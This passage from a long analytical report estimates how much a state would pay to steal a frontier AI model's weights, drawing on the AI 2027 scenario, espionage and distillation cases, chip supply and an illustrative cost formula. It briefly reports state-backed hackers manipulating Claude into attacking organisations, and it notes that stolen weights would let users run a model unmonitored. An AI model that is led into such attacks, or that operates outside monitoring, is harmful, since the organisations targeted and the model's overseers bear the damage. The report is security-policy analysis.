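|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |

A state that is 18 months behind on a moderately useful model would pay almost as much as one that is three months behind on a model worth 20 times more per month. Estimates that consider only the model's power leave out how far behind the state is.

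In practice, a month's lead would become more valuable as AI sped up research. By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI speeds up its research 25-fold, up from tenfold in June, while DeepCent's speeds up its own research tenfold. At OpenBrain's June and August rates, two months of its work would equal 20 to 50 months of research at the normal pace, so a two-month gap between the companies means a very large gap in what their models can do. This weakens the case against a second theft, and some of China's leaders in the scenario suggest trying harder to steal the weights again. But a stolen model would also become outdated more quickly, and DeepCent is slower mainly because it has too few chips, which a theft would not change.

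The real gap between Chinese and American models is hard to measure. Lohn put it at about half a year in April 2026. By July, Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap with the frontier, according to *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026). A smaller gap should lower what China would spend to steal a model that the public can already use. The effect is less clear for the models that American companies keep for their own use, which may be much further ahead.

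### The price of keeping a state out

The case for stronger security doesn't depend on certainty that AI will decide the balance of power. Nevo proposes that the US government spend two to three years developing the tools to protect AI systems at SL5, even if it doesn't use all of them immediately. If AI then became critical to national security, the country could protect it quickly instead of first spending years developing the tools.

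Nevo thinks companies won't do this on their own. They would suffer only part of the harm from theft or sabotage, and a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind competitors that did not. The largest expense in the proposal is a set of highly secure, government-owned data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

That is well over ten times the OC5 budget. Much of the money would pay for computing that the country might have wanted anyway, and the facilities would protect many models and guard against tampering and sabotage as well as theft, so the figure is not an estimate of what the weights are worth. Still, the comparison suggests that stopping a determined state could cost far more than the attack.

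Money may not replace the years of preparation either. Dean reports that 15 of the 27 workshop participants doubted that the government could secure an entire frontier AI project at SL5 within six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion on it.

### If the premises are wrong

The scenario assumes that AI automates AI research in 2027 and that China's leaders understand what that means. Given those premises, it is unsurprising that they make stealing the AI a priority. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their forecast for the years after 2026 as much less well grounded than the earlier part. The scenario isn't evidence that its premises will hold, but it helps in estimating what a state might pay if they do.

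How much a state would pay depends on what its leaders believe, whether or not they are right. In *AI 2027*, China's leader distrusts software companies and commits to AI only in mid-2026, after hawks in the party warn that the race can no longer be ignored. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) suggests that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they would expect much less from a stolen model than the strategic argument implies.

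The same post describes a November 2026 warning in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. If China's leaders do share it, they might pay more for stolen weights to avoid being left behind, or they might hesitate to run a stolen model that they could not control.

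A state that fears a rival's lead could also try to slow the rival down. If only their relative position mattered, delaying the rival by six months would be as good as catching up by six months. Dean expects sabotage to help the leader more, because better AI makes better hackers. By December 2027 in the forecast, American attacks slow DeepCent's progress by 40 percent, while Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain's by only 5 percent. On those assumptions, a country that is behind has more to gain from theft than from sabotage. Dean acknowledged that the scenario could change considerably if attacks are generally more effective than he assumes. Sabotage could then be the better choice for both sides.

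Finally, a state can spend the money on its own programme. In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI companies' research and sends more than 80 percent of its new chips to one giant site, so the theft supports a much larger domestic effort. By August 2027, China expects that it will have to train its own models from then on. It also seeks an arms control treaty, which the United States rejects. Some in China urge action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips come from. Even a $1 billion theft would cost far less than a war over Taiwan.

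### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, Dean and several others who wrote the scenario decided that its timing might be about right after all. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

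The AI 2027 forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

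This disagreement has little effect on the price. If the weights of a superhuman AI researcher would be worth $10 billion to a state, the opportunity to steal them is worth up to $6 billion given a 60 percent chance that one will exist next year, and up to $4.5 billion given a 45 percent chance. A government that put the chance at 5 percent would pay at most $500 million. The new forecasts will raise what a state would pay only if its leaders come to hold similar views.

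If Nevo's security programme began now, it would finish between late 2028 and late 2029. A superhuman AI researcher that arrived in 2027 would therefore have weaker protection, and a state might be able to steal its weights for much less than $1 billion.

Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a model, and maybe the weights too. A state with the recipe and enough chips could train its own version, so the weights would be worth stealing only for the time and money they would save on training.

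## What states and companies have been seen to do

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. It did note other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, China steals a frontier model's weights in February 2027.

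The incidents that have become public since then also involve something other than weights, but they provide some evidence of what states and companies want from AI developers and how little they have had to spend trying to get it.

### Bugs, break-ins and false identities

The best-documented incident is a criminal case against an OpenAI engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports that staff found the recorder in September 2026 in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He is presumed innocent, and the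 charge does not concern model weights.

The recorder was a $14 circuit board, according to Leavy's *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (2026). If a foreign government was behind the operation, it cost more than that, because someone also had to recruit and support the engineer. Prosecutors allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought business-class tickets home for the engineer's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The known expenses would still fit easily within the $10,000 budget of OC2, RAND's second tier of attacker.

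Other intruders seem to have spent little too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Three Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI in 2026 using a model made by its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News. Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026), citing the New York Times, describes an alleged Chinese plot around the head of Nvidia that seems to have been about chips.

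Some would-be insiders apply for jobs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and would probably continue to. The company also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Some of the false applicants may only want the salary, but if a spy gets the job, the developer pays the spy's wages, which makes this a very cheap way for a state to gain access.

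### The distillation campaigns

There is far more evidence of distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

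In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused those three companies and three others (Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, and that it greatly shortened development times and reduced costs. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

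The blogger zeetwii estimates that these 16 million exchanges cost at most $3.2 million. That assumes 8,000 tokens per exchange, or 128 billion in total, and a price of $25 per million tokens, which Anthropic then charged for its most expensive model. The 8,000 figure is the top of a range the blogger found with a quick search. But Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, which would cost $3.75 million to $10 million at the same price.

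The table divides Lambert's totals among the companies in proportion to their exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | Cost by zeetwii's method | Cost with Lambert's token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 to $91,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | $680,000 | $770,000 to $2.1 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $2.6 million | $2.9 million to $7.9 million |
| All three | 16.55 million | $3.3 million | $3.75 million to $10 million |

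The companies may have paid much less per token than this. According to the three agencies, they saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. But the table leaves out the staff who ran the campaigns, the computing power needed to train on the results, and any campaigns that Anthropic missed or that targeted other companies' models. So a few million dollars is a rough price for the part of the substitute that outsiders can see.

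### What the copying was worth

Nobody outside the companies can measure how much they gained from distillation. According to CNAS, an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. CNAS instead infers a benefit from the companies' behaviour, arguing that for skilled firms in a fiercely competitive market, it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to keep distilling if it didn't help.

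That inference is reasonable, but it gives only a lower bound. If MiniMax spent $8 million, its persistence suggests that it expected to gain more than that. The expected gain could have been $10 million or $1 billion.

By Lambert's estimate, a third of the tokens taken from Claude would be about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train R1. CNAS overstates the difference when it says that a third would exceed R1's set by orders of magnitude. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, or roughly 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's whole set. The comparison is much stronger for MiniMax, which accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges.

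DeepSeek reported that training V3 cost $5.6 million, a figure the three agencies call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At zeetwii's price, DeepSeek's known exchanges with Claude would add less than 2 percent to that figure. The agencies' objection therefore matters only if DeepSeek took far more than Anthropic detected, or if the "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data itself. The first is possible, since the agencies list a dozen American models that DeepSeek distilled. The second is close to the replacement cost, which could be many times what DeepSeek paid.

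### Company money and state money

All of this was company spending. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than that it ordered or paid for them. CNAS points out that the three campaigns against Claude used similar methods, and suggests that they may have been coordinated. But the similarity could also come from the companies using the same suppliers. The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that resell access to American models.

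A company's choice to distil a model is also weak evidence of whether a state would prefer theft. Lohn told the congressional commission that it was unclear whether distillation broke American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. A company that distils a model therefore takes a modest legal risk, while one that broke in and copied the weights would be committing an obvious crime and could lose its foreign customers and suppliers. Intelligence agencies routinely break other countries' laws, so the legal risk would probably deter them less.

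The Chinese state can benefit from the campaigns without paying for them. China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and other companies for military modernisation and mass surveillance, according to CNAS. Once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can distil from the copy. If the government gets better models this way for free, its spending will look low however much it values AI.

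In the one clear case of state-backed hackers using a frontier model, they did not need the weights either. CFR's *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* describes how hackers sponsored by the Chinese state manipulated Claude into attacking more than 30 organisations, with AI agents carrying out up to 90 percent of the work on their own. Lohn says the techniques were ordinary and the advantage came from the number of approaches the AI could try.

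Access to Claude gave those hackers a cheap alternative to owning it, but the serious drawback was that Anthropic noticed what they were doing and disclosed it publicly. A stolen copy would have let them work unobserved and without having to trick the model. The weights would mostly give such a user secrecy and control, which a state might pay a lot for in wartime but not much for in an ordinary operation.

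### Lohn's testimony on China's motives

Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity, gave the fullest public account of why China might or might not steal American AI. He first noted that hackers linked to China attacked US government agencies and defence contractors more than twenty years ago, and took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. In 2015, China and the US agreed not to use hacking for commercial gain. Lohn remembers optimism at the time that China might keep the agreement, but hears much less of it now.

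He nevertheless thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, because it competes on how widely its AI is used, blocks American AI services, may distrust foreign models, and had bought none of the newly permitted American chips. The government apparently prefers to support domestic chipmakers even if that means chip shortages.

China's block on ChatGPT is weak evidence that it wouldn't want to steal model weights. The block keeps the Chinese public away from a service that an American company controls, but stolen weights would run on Chinese machines, and Chinese engineers could retrain them to follow the official line. The refusal to buy chips is stronger evidence. A government that accepts a shortage now for the sake of independence later is putting a fairly low value on quick gains, which are most of what a stolen model offers.

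Lohn, however, also lists what China and its companies have been willing to do. China has recruited AI researchers through generous programmes such as Thousand Talents and coerced others into returning. Chinese companies have smuggled controlled chips against the wishes of both the US and Chinese governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have all accused China of training copies of their models on the models' outputs.

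He also sees the motive for theft growing, mainly because of cybersecurity. Leading models had begun to find software flaws faster than people could. Anthropic's Mythos added to the motive because China could not test it without stealing it. The companies also held a list of thousands of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to any intelligence agency and which a thief could steal without taking the weights.

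Later events support this part of his argument. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China, and the first of the six AI risks he listed was the political risk that people will use AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition. But he considers these models important, and he might have to approve any theft of their weights because his ministry runs China's foreign intelligence.

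Three months later, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects much of the world's data, according to Faisal. The agency also says that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them one day. A state with a large archive of such messages might pay a great deal for the discoveries, but it might not need the weights, since a mathematical discovery can fit in a short document.

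In April 2026, Lohn concluded that China's incentives were mixed overall, which fits the record well. He did not put a monetary value on them.

### How well developers protect the weights now

How much a state spends on stealing weights depends on the defences it faces. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below SL3. The story relied on two people familiar with the assessments, according to Faisal, and Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic fairly objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, since outsiders may miss defences that a company does not disclose.

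Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly the same level. Anthropic said in August that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated state attacks. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had made no public commitment about security.

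The companies are trying to improve their security. Constantin, citing another Financial Times report, says that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles, that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services to watch for risks among its own staff, and that Meta keeps most employees out of the building where its most advanced AI group works. These measures mainly address insiders. Bengio and colleagues think developers could make some other improvements quickly, but that securing the hardware supply chain and the buildings would probably take years.

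An SL3 company has not prepared for an OC4 operation, which has a budget of up to $10 million. A leading intelligence agency therefore has good reason to try at that price before it considers spending more, though this doesn't mean that any state with $10 million could steal the weights.

### Why low spending doesn't show low willingness

If $10 million is enough to steal the weights, a state willing to spend at most $20 million and a state willing to spend $1 billion would both spend $10 million. An outsider who could see all of both agencies' accounts still could not tell which state was willing to spend more.

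Outsiders don't have states' spending records, and they may not learn of a theft at all, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A theft might later show up as a sudden improvement in another country's models, but the cause would be hard to identify. CNAS finds that outsiders can't separate the effects of distillation from those of a company's own research priorities, and theft would add a third possible explanation.

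The lack of a known theft is therefore very weak evidence of how much a state would pay. Suppose a theft costs $10 million, and an analyst thinks a state is equally likely to be willing to pay up to $1 billion or only up to $5 million. Only a state willing to pay $1 billion would attempt the theft. If such a state had a 50 percent chance of having succeeded by now, and one theft in ten became public, it would have a 5 percent chance of being behind a publicly known theft. If no theft is publicly known, the analyst should lower the probability that the state would pay $1 billion from 50 percent to about 49 percent. Even if every theft became public, that probability would fall only to 33 percent.

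Distillation complicates the inference in a different way, because a good substitute does reduce what a state would pay for the weights. Suppose a frontier model is worth $1 billion to a state, and distillation provides $800 million of that value for $10 million. The state would gain $790 million from distillation, so it should pay at most $210 million for the weights. If American companies stopped distillation, that maximum would rise to $1 billion, although the model would be worth the same to the state.

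The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which would make the copied data less useful. In April 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish companies involved in distillation. Distillation, like theft, is cheap under present defences but may not stay so.

Chip smuggling is better evidence of how much buyers will spend. Unlike a model, a chip can't be copied by querying it, so buyers have to pay for each one, and Chinese companies have spent billions of dollars on smuggled chips despite the legal risk. That is at least a hundred times the estimated cost of the exchanges with Claude. The sum isn't an estimate of what a state would pay for weights, because the buyers were companies and the chips can be used for years. But it does show that spending can be low on one route to better AI and very high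 on another, depending on what each route costs.

A state would reveal more about how much it would pay for weights if they were harder to steal. If developers reached SL4, an agency that mounted a $100 million operation against one of them would show that it valued the weights at at least $100 million. If no attack came to light, outsiders still could not tell whether the agency had given up or had stolen the weights undetected.

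## Which assumptions turn millions into billions

States' past spending can't reveal the most they would pay for a frontier model's weights, but an analyst can estimate it from what a state would gain. The formula below is an illustration, not a published model:

W = p × m × v × u − K

W is the most a state should spend on one attempt to steal the weights. It depends on five inputs:

- p is the chance that the state ends up with weights it can use.
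- m is the number of months it gains over its next-best route, such as training its own model or downloading a free one.
- v is the value of one of those months to a state that could use the model as widely as it liked.
- u is the share of that value the state can realise with the chips and staff it has.
- K is the expected cost, in dollars, of what it would lose besides money, such as exposed spies or good relations with the victim's government.

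*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) calculates an attacker's expected payoff as pV − C, the simpler formula behind the break-even probability. If K is zero, W is the cost at which that payoff falls to zero. The formula assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses. This fits stolen money better than stolen weights, because the developer keeps its copy and the thief may gain much more or less than the developer loses.

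*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) measures an attacker's benefit per unit of time, as v does. In that model, the defender can end the benefit by repairing the flaw that let the attacker in. But a developer can't take back stolen weights, so the thief benefits until it could have obtained an equally good model without the theft.

### Three cases

The table assumes a 30 percent chance of success and sets K at zero. The inputs are invented.

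| Case | m | v | u | Value if the theft succeeds | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 months | $50 million | 0.2 | $60 million | $18 million |
| Middle | 6 months | $1 billion | 0.5 | $3 billion | $900 million |
| High | 12 months | $10 billion | 0.8 | $96 billion | $28.8 billion |

The highest result is 1,600 times the lowest, mostly because the value of a month (v) varies by a factor of 200. The share the state can realise (u) varies by a factor of 4, and the months gained (m) by a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, v accounts for 72 percent of the spread, u for 19 percent and m for 9 percent.

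Changing the low case's inputs one at a time gives the same ranking. Raising v to $10 billion increases W from $18 million to $3.6 billion. Raising u to 0.8 increases W to only $72 million, and raising m to 12 months increases it to $36 million.

The chance of success, p, is the same in all three cases, but it is also uncertain. Raising p from 5 percent to 90 percent would multiply W by 18, more than the factor of 8 that u and m contribute together. Even so, if two analysts disagree about whether a state would pay millions or billions, they are probably disagreeing about v.

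### What a month is worth

The low value, $50 million a month, is close to the $42 million a month ($500 million a year) in the earlier example of a state running 10,000 copies of a stolen model.

The high value, $10 billion a month, is much harder to justify on economic grounds. If AI adds 0.5 percent a year to output, as the International Monetary Fund estimates, a $20 trillion economy would gain $100 billion in the first year, or $8.3 billion a month. To be worth $10 billion a month, one stolen model would have to add more to output, beyond what the state's next-best model adds, than the Fund expects from all AI. An analyst who uses $10 billion is therefore assuming either that AI will transform the economy or that the model has great military or scientific value.

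Banerjee lists what a thief could do with the weights, and the uses differ greatly in value. The table adds wider use in the economy to that list.

| Use | Likely value | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the public | Little, because the developer can undercut the thief | Very many |
| Selling copies to other states | Perhaps $100 million or more from a buyer | Almost none |
| Surveillance, hacking or weapons development | Depends on the task, and could be high for a single operation | From a few to very many |
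| Replacing or assisting workers across the economy | High if the model is much better than free ones | Very many |
| Speeding up AI research | Potentially the highest | Many, for experiments as well as for the model |

Banerjee allows one exception to the first row. A thief might profit from selling access to a model that the developer had not released, if it offered better performance for its price than anything on sale. But the developer would probably then release its best model and undercut the thief. The market for copies also looks small, since Banerjee expects that only countries racing to build human-level AI would buy them.

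Research is the use most likely to raise v into the billions. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. A state with enough chips would make as much progress in six months with such a model as in 30 months of ordinary research.

A thief might also learn from the weights how to build better models. Banerjee suggests that if a company had trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could learn some of the company's methods by questioning the model. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that the training data of current models includes those methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, but they treat the methods as a separate target with a different kind of value.

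Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had stolen this technique before its publication would not have had a model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The researchers therefore consider some methods more valuable strategically, in some respects, than any single model. How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon a better method replaces the stolen one and others discover it, which could take weeks or years.

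Stealing the methods used to build a model may be the next-best option for a state with plenty of chips, which lowers m. A state with few chips needs the finished model, but will also struggle to use it widely.

### How much of the value a state can use

A developer that has just trained a model already has the chips to run it, but a thief who steals the weights gets none of those chips. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the developer's chips could run millions of copies at once.

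The number of copies also depends on how much computing each task takes. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work longer. If a model needs 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. A state could then have one of the best models in the world but use it for only a few priorities.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100 equivalent. The data centre could run about 10,000 copies of a stolen model if each needed the computing power of eight H100s, but only about 100 if each needed that of 800.

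At that price, the chips for 100 ordinary copies would cost about $63 million. If a state needed 100 copies to get the $60 million benefit in the low case, and had to buy the chips just for this, it should pay nothing for the weights. The theft might still be worthwhile if the chips would last four years and the state had other work for them, because six months of their use would then cost about $8 million.

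China is much better placed than that, but it has far fewer chips than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. It also estimates that China had smuggled in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's total, equivalent to about two million H100s, could run 250,000 copies at eight chips each if China used the chips for nothing else.

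Those totals overstate what China can do with the chips it makes itself. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

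Chinese companies have also rented American chips through cloud services. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60 percent to China's computing power, though nobody knows how much China actually rents. Running stolen weights on a foreign company's machines would be risky, but a state could move ordinary work to rented chips and run the stolen model at home.

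The United States restricted this option on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres already providing this service must get a licence by 17 February 2027. The US Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip exports.

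If rented chips add 60 percent to China's computing power, losing them all would reduce the total by 38 percent. If u were proportional to the number of chips, it would fall from 0.5 to about 0.31. The effect on a small project would be much weaker, because the rule applies only above a threshold equal to roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could run about 95 copies of the model in the example, which might be enough for a team of hackers but not for a national economy.

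### How many months a theft gains

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In the middle case, each month adds $150 million to W, so gaps in that range would give ceilings of $600 million to $2.1 billion.

A state without its own AI developers can download the best open-weight model, so it isn't necessarily further behind than China. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the test data are public, but eight to ten months when they are private. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would perform on a state's own work, since developers can't train on their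 questions.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the best closed ones at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

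These comparisons mostly use models that the public can already try. If a state steals a model three months before its release, and free models take another four months to match it, the state gains seven months, minus the time it needs to get the weights running. If another company unexpectedly releases an equally good free model after two months, the remaining months are worth nothing.

The value of a month usually falls over that period too, as the state's alternatives improve. If the stolen model's advantage shrinks steadily to zero, the average month is worth half as much as the first, so an analyst who uses the first month's value for v will overestimate W by a factor of two.

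Chip restrictions affect m and u in opposite directions. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot usually publishes a major release every six months, and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

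In the middle case, lowering u from 0.5 to 0.31 and raising m from six months to nine reduces W only slightly, from $900 million to $837 million. If m rose to 12 months instead, W would be $1.1 billion. The new rule could therefore make China willing to pay more for stolen weights even though it would have fewer chips to run them on.

### Exposure and retaliation

The three cases leave out K, the loss a state expects from exposed tools and damaged relations. If K is $100 million, W in the low case falls from $18 million to minus $82 million, and the state should not attempt the theft even if it cost nothing. The same loss would barely change the middle and high results.

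K depends partly on how the state uses the model. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to check whether a suspicious model is a stolen copy. This works if the thief publishes the weights or sells access, but not if an agency uses the model only on its own machines. A theft may also prevent the state from carrying out a better one later, as in *AI 2027*, although Banerjee would not be surprised if a thief had many chances.

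Setting K at zero is least realistic in the high case. If a model is worth $10 billion a month because it could decide the balance of power, the country it was stolen from has a strong reason to retaliate. A 1 percent chance of a war that would cost the thief $3 trillion has an expected cost of $30 billion, which is more than W in the high case.

### Why states would bid differently

The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI counts, so most states that might want a stolen model have few chips to run it on. The table gives four invented examples, again with a 30 percent chance of success and a K of zero.

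| State | m | v | u | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large economy with its own AI companies and a moderate supply of chips | 6 months | $1 billion | 0.5 | $900 million |
| Equally large economy with very few chips | 6 months | $1 billion | 0.05 | $90 million |
| Small state that wants the model only for hacking | 6 months | $20 million | 0.9 | $32 million |
| Large economy whose own models are two months behind | 2 months | $1 billion | 0.5 | $300 million |

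The second state bids a tenth as much as the first because it can run only a tenth as many copies. It could run a free model on the same chips, so all it gains from the theft is a better model for a small number of tasks. The small state needs few copies, so it can get nearly all the value the model has for it, but that value is low.

A state with few chips might plan to sell the weights. If a buyer would pay $100 million, the figure Banerjee suggests, a 30 percent chance of having something to sell adds $30 million to the second state's W. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who can't use a stolen method might sell it to someone who can. But after a sale, another government has a copy of the model and knows about the theft, which could raise K.

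States also differ in how much they could earn from a better model. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. A better model might therefore be worth relatively little to them commercially. Or they may earn so little partly because their models are worse, in which case a stolen one could be worth a lot.

### Why W is a ceiling and not a forecast

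A state that spent W on the attempt would break even on average. An agency that already has a cheap way in should spend more only if the extra money raises its chance of success enough to justify the expense.

Each extra percentage point in the chance of success (p) is worth $600,000 in the low case, $30 million in the middle case and $960 million in the high case. An agency in the middle case should therefore pay up to $150 million more to raise p from 30 to 35 percent.

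Better security makes an attack more expensive and also lowers W. Suppose a company's defences reduce the chance of success to 5 percent. W falls to $3 million in the low case, $150 million in the middle case and $4.8 billion in the high case. A $10 million attempt would then cost more than W in the low case but far less than W in the other two. To bring W below $10 million in the high case, the company would have to reduce the chance of success to about one in 10,000.

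The agency's budget can also keep spending far below W. The middle case's $900 million is more than North Korea's alleged annual spending on all its cyber operations. The high case's $28.8 billion is more than two and a half times the NSA's leaked budget for 2013. An agency that believes v is $10 billion may therefore have to persuade the country's leaders before it can act on that belief.

### Where the earlier estimates fit

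None of the main methods of pricing the weights covers all five inputs. The table shows what each method measures and what an analyst would have to add.

| Approach | What it measures | Inputs it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's tiers of attackers | The budget available for an operation | m, v, u and K |
| Cost of training a model | Money the thief saves by not training one | m, v, u and K |
| Chip and AI subsidies | A rough guide to v | p, u and K |
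| Past intelligence operations | Spending on other kinds of secrets | m, v and u |
| Scenarios in which AI decides the balance of power | v, and sometimes m | Usually u and K |
| Distillation and other observed behaviour | The cost of some alternatives to theft, which limit m | v and K |
| Banerjee's $100 million sale | What a buyer might pay for a copy | p and K |

The $1 billion budget in RAND's top tier is close to the middle case's $900 million, but the two figures are unrelated. If v were $500 million instead of $1 billion, W would fall to $450 million, but RAND's budget would not change.

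The formula counts the time a state gains by stealing a model, but omits the training costs it saves if it would otherwise have trained an equivalent one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that training costs fall fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a $500 million model six months later would cost about $250 million, which the state would save by stealing it.

If a successful theft also saved the state $250 million in training costs, W would rise from $18 million to $93 million in the low case, but only from $900 million to $975 million in the middle case. Training costs are therefore a useful guide to W only when a stolen model would mainly save money rather than time. The state would save less if it kept training its own models so it could build the next generation.

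Scenarios such as *AI 2027* have the opposite weakness. They reach very high values by assuming that a few months' lead could be decisive, but a reader who takes only that assumption from them will overlook the thief's shortage of chips and the victim's response. With a v of $10 billion, an m of 12 months and a u of 0.05, W is $1.8 billion before subtracting K. A 1 percent chance of a war costing $3 trillion would add an expected loss of $30 billion, far more than the theft would be worth.
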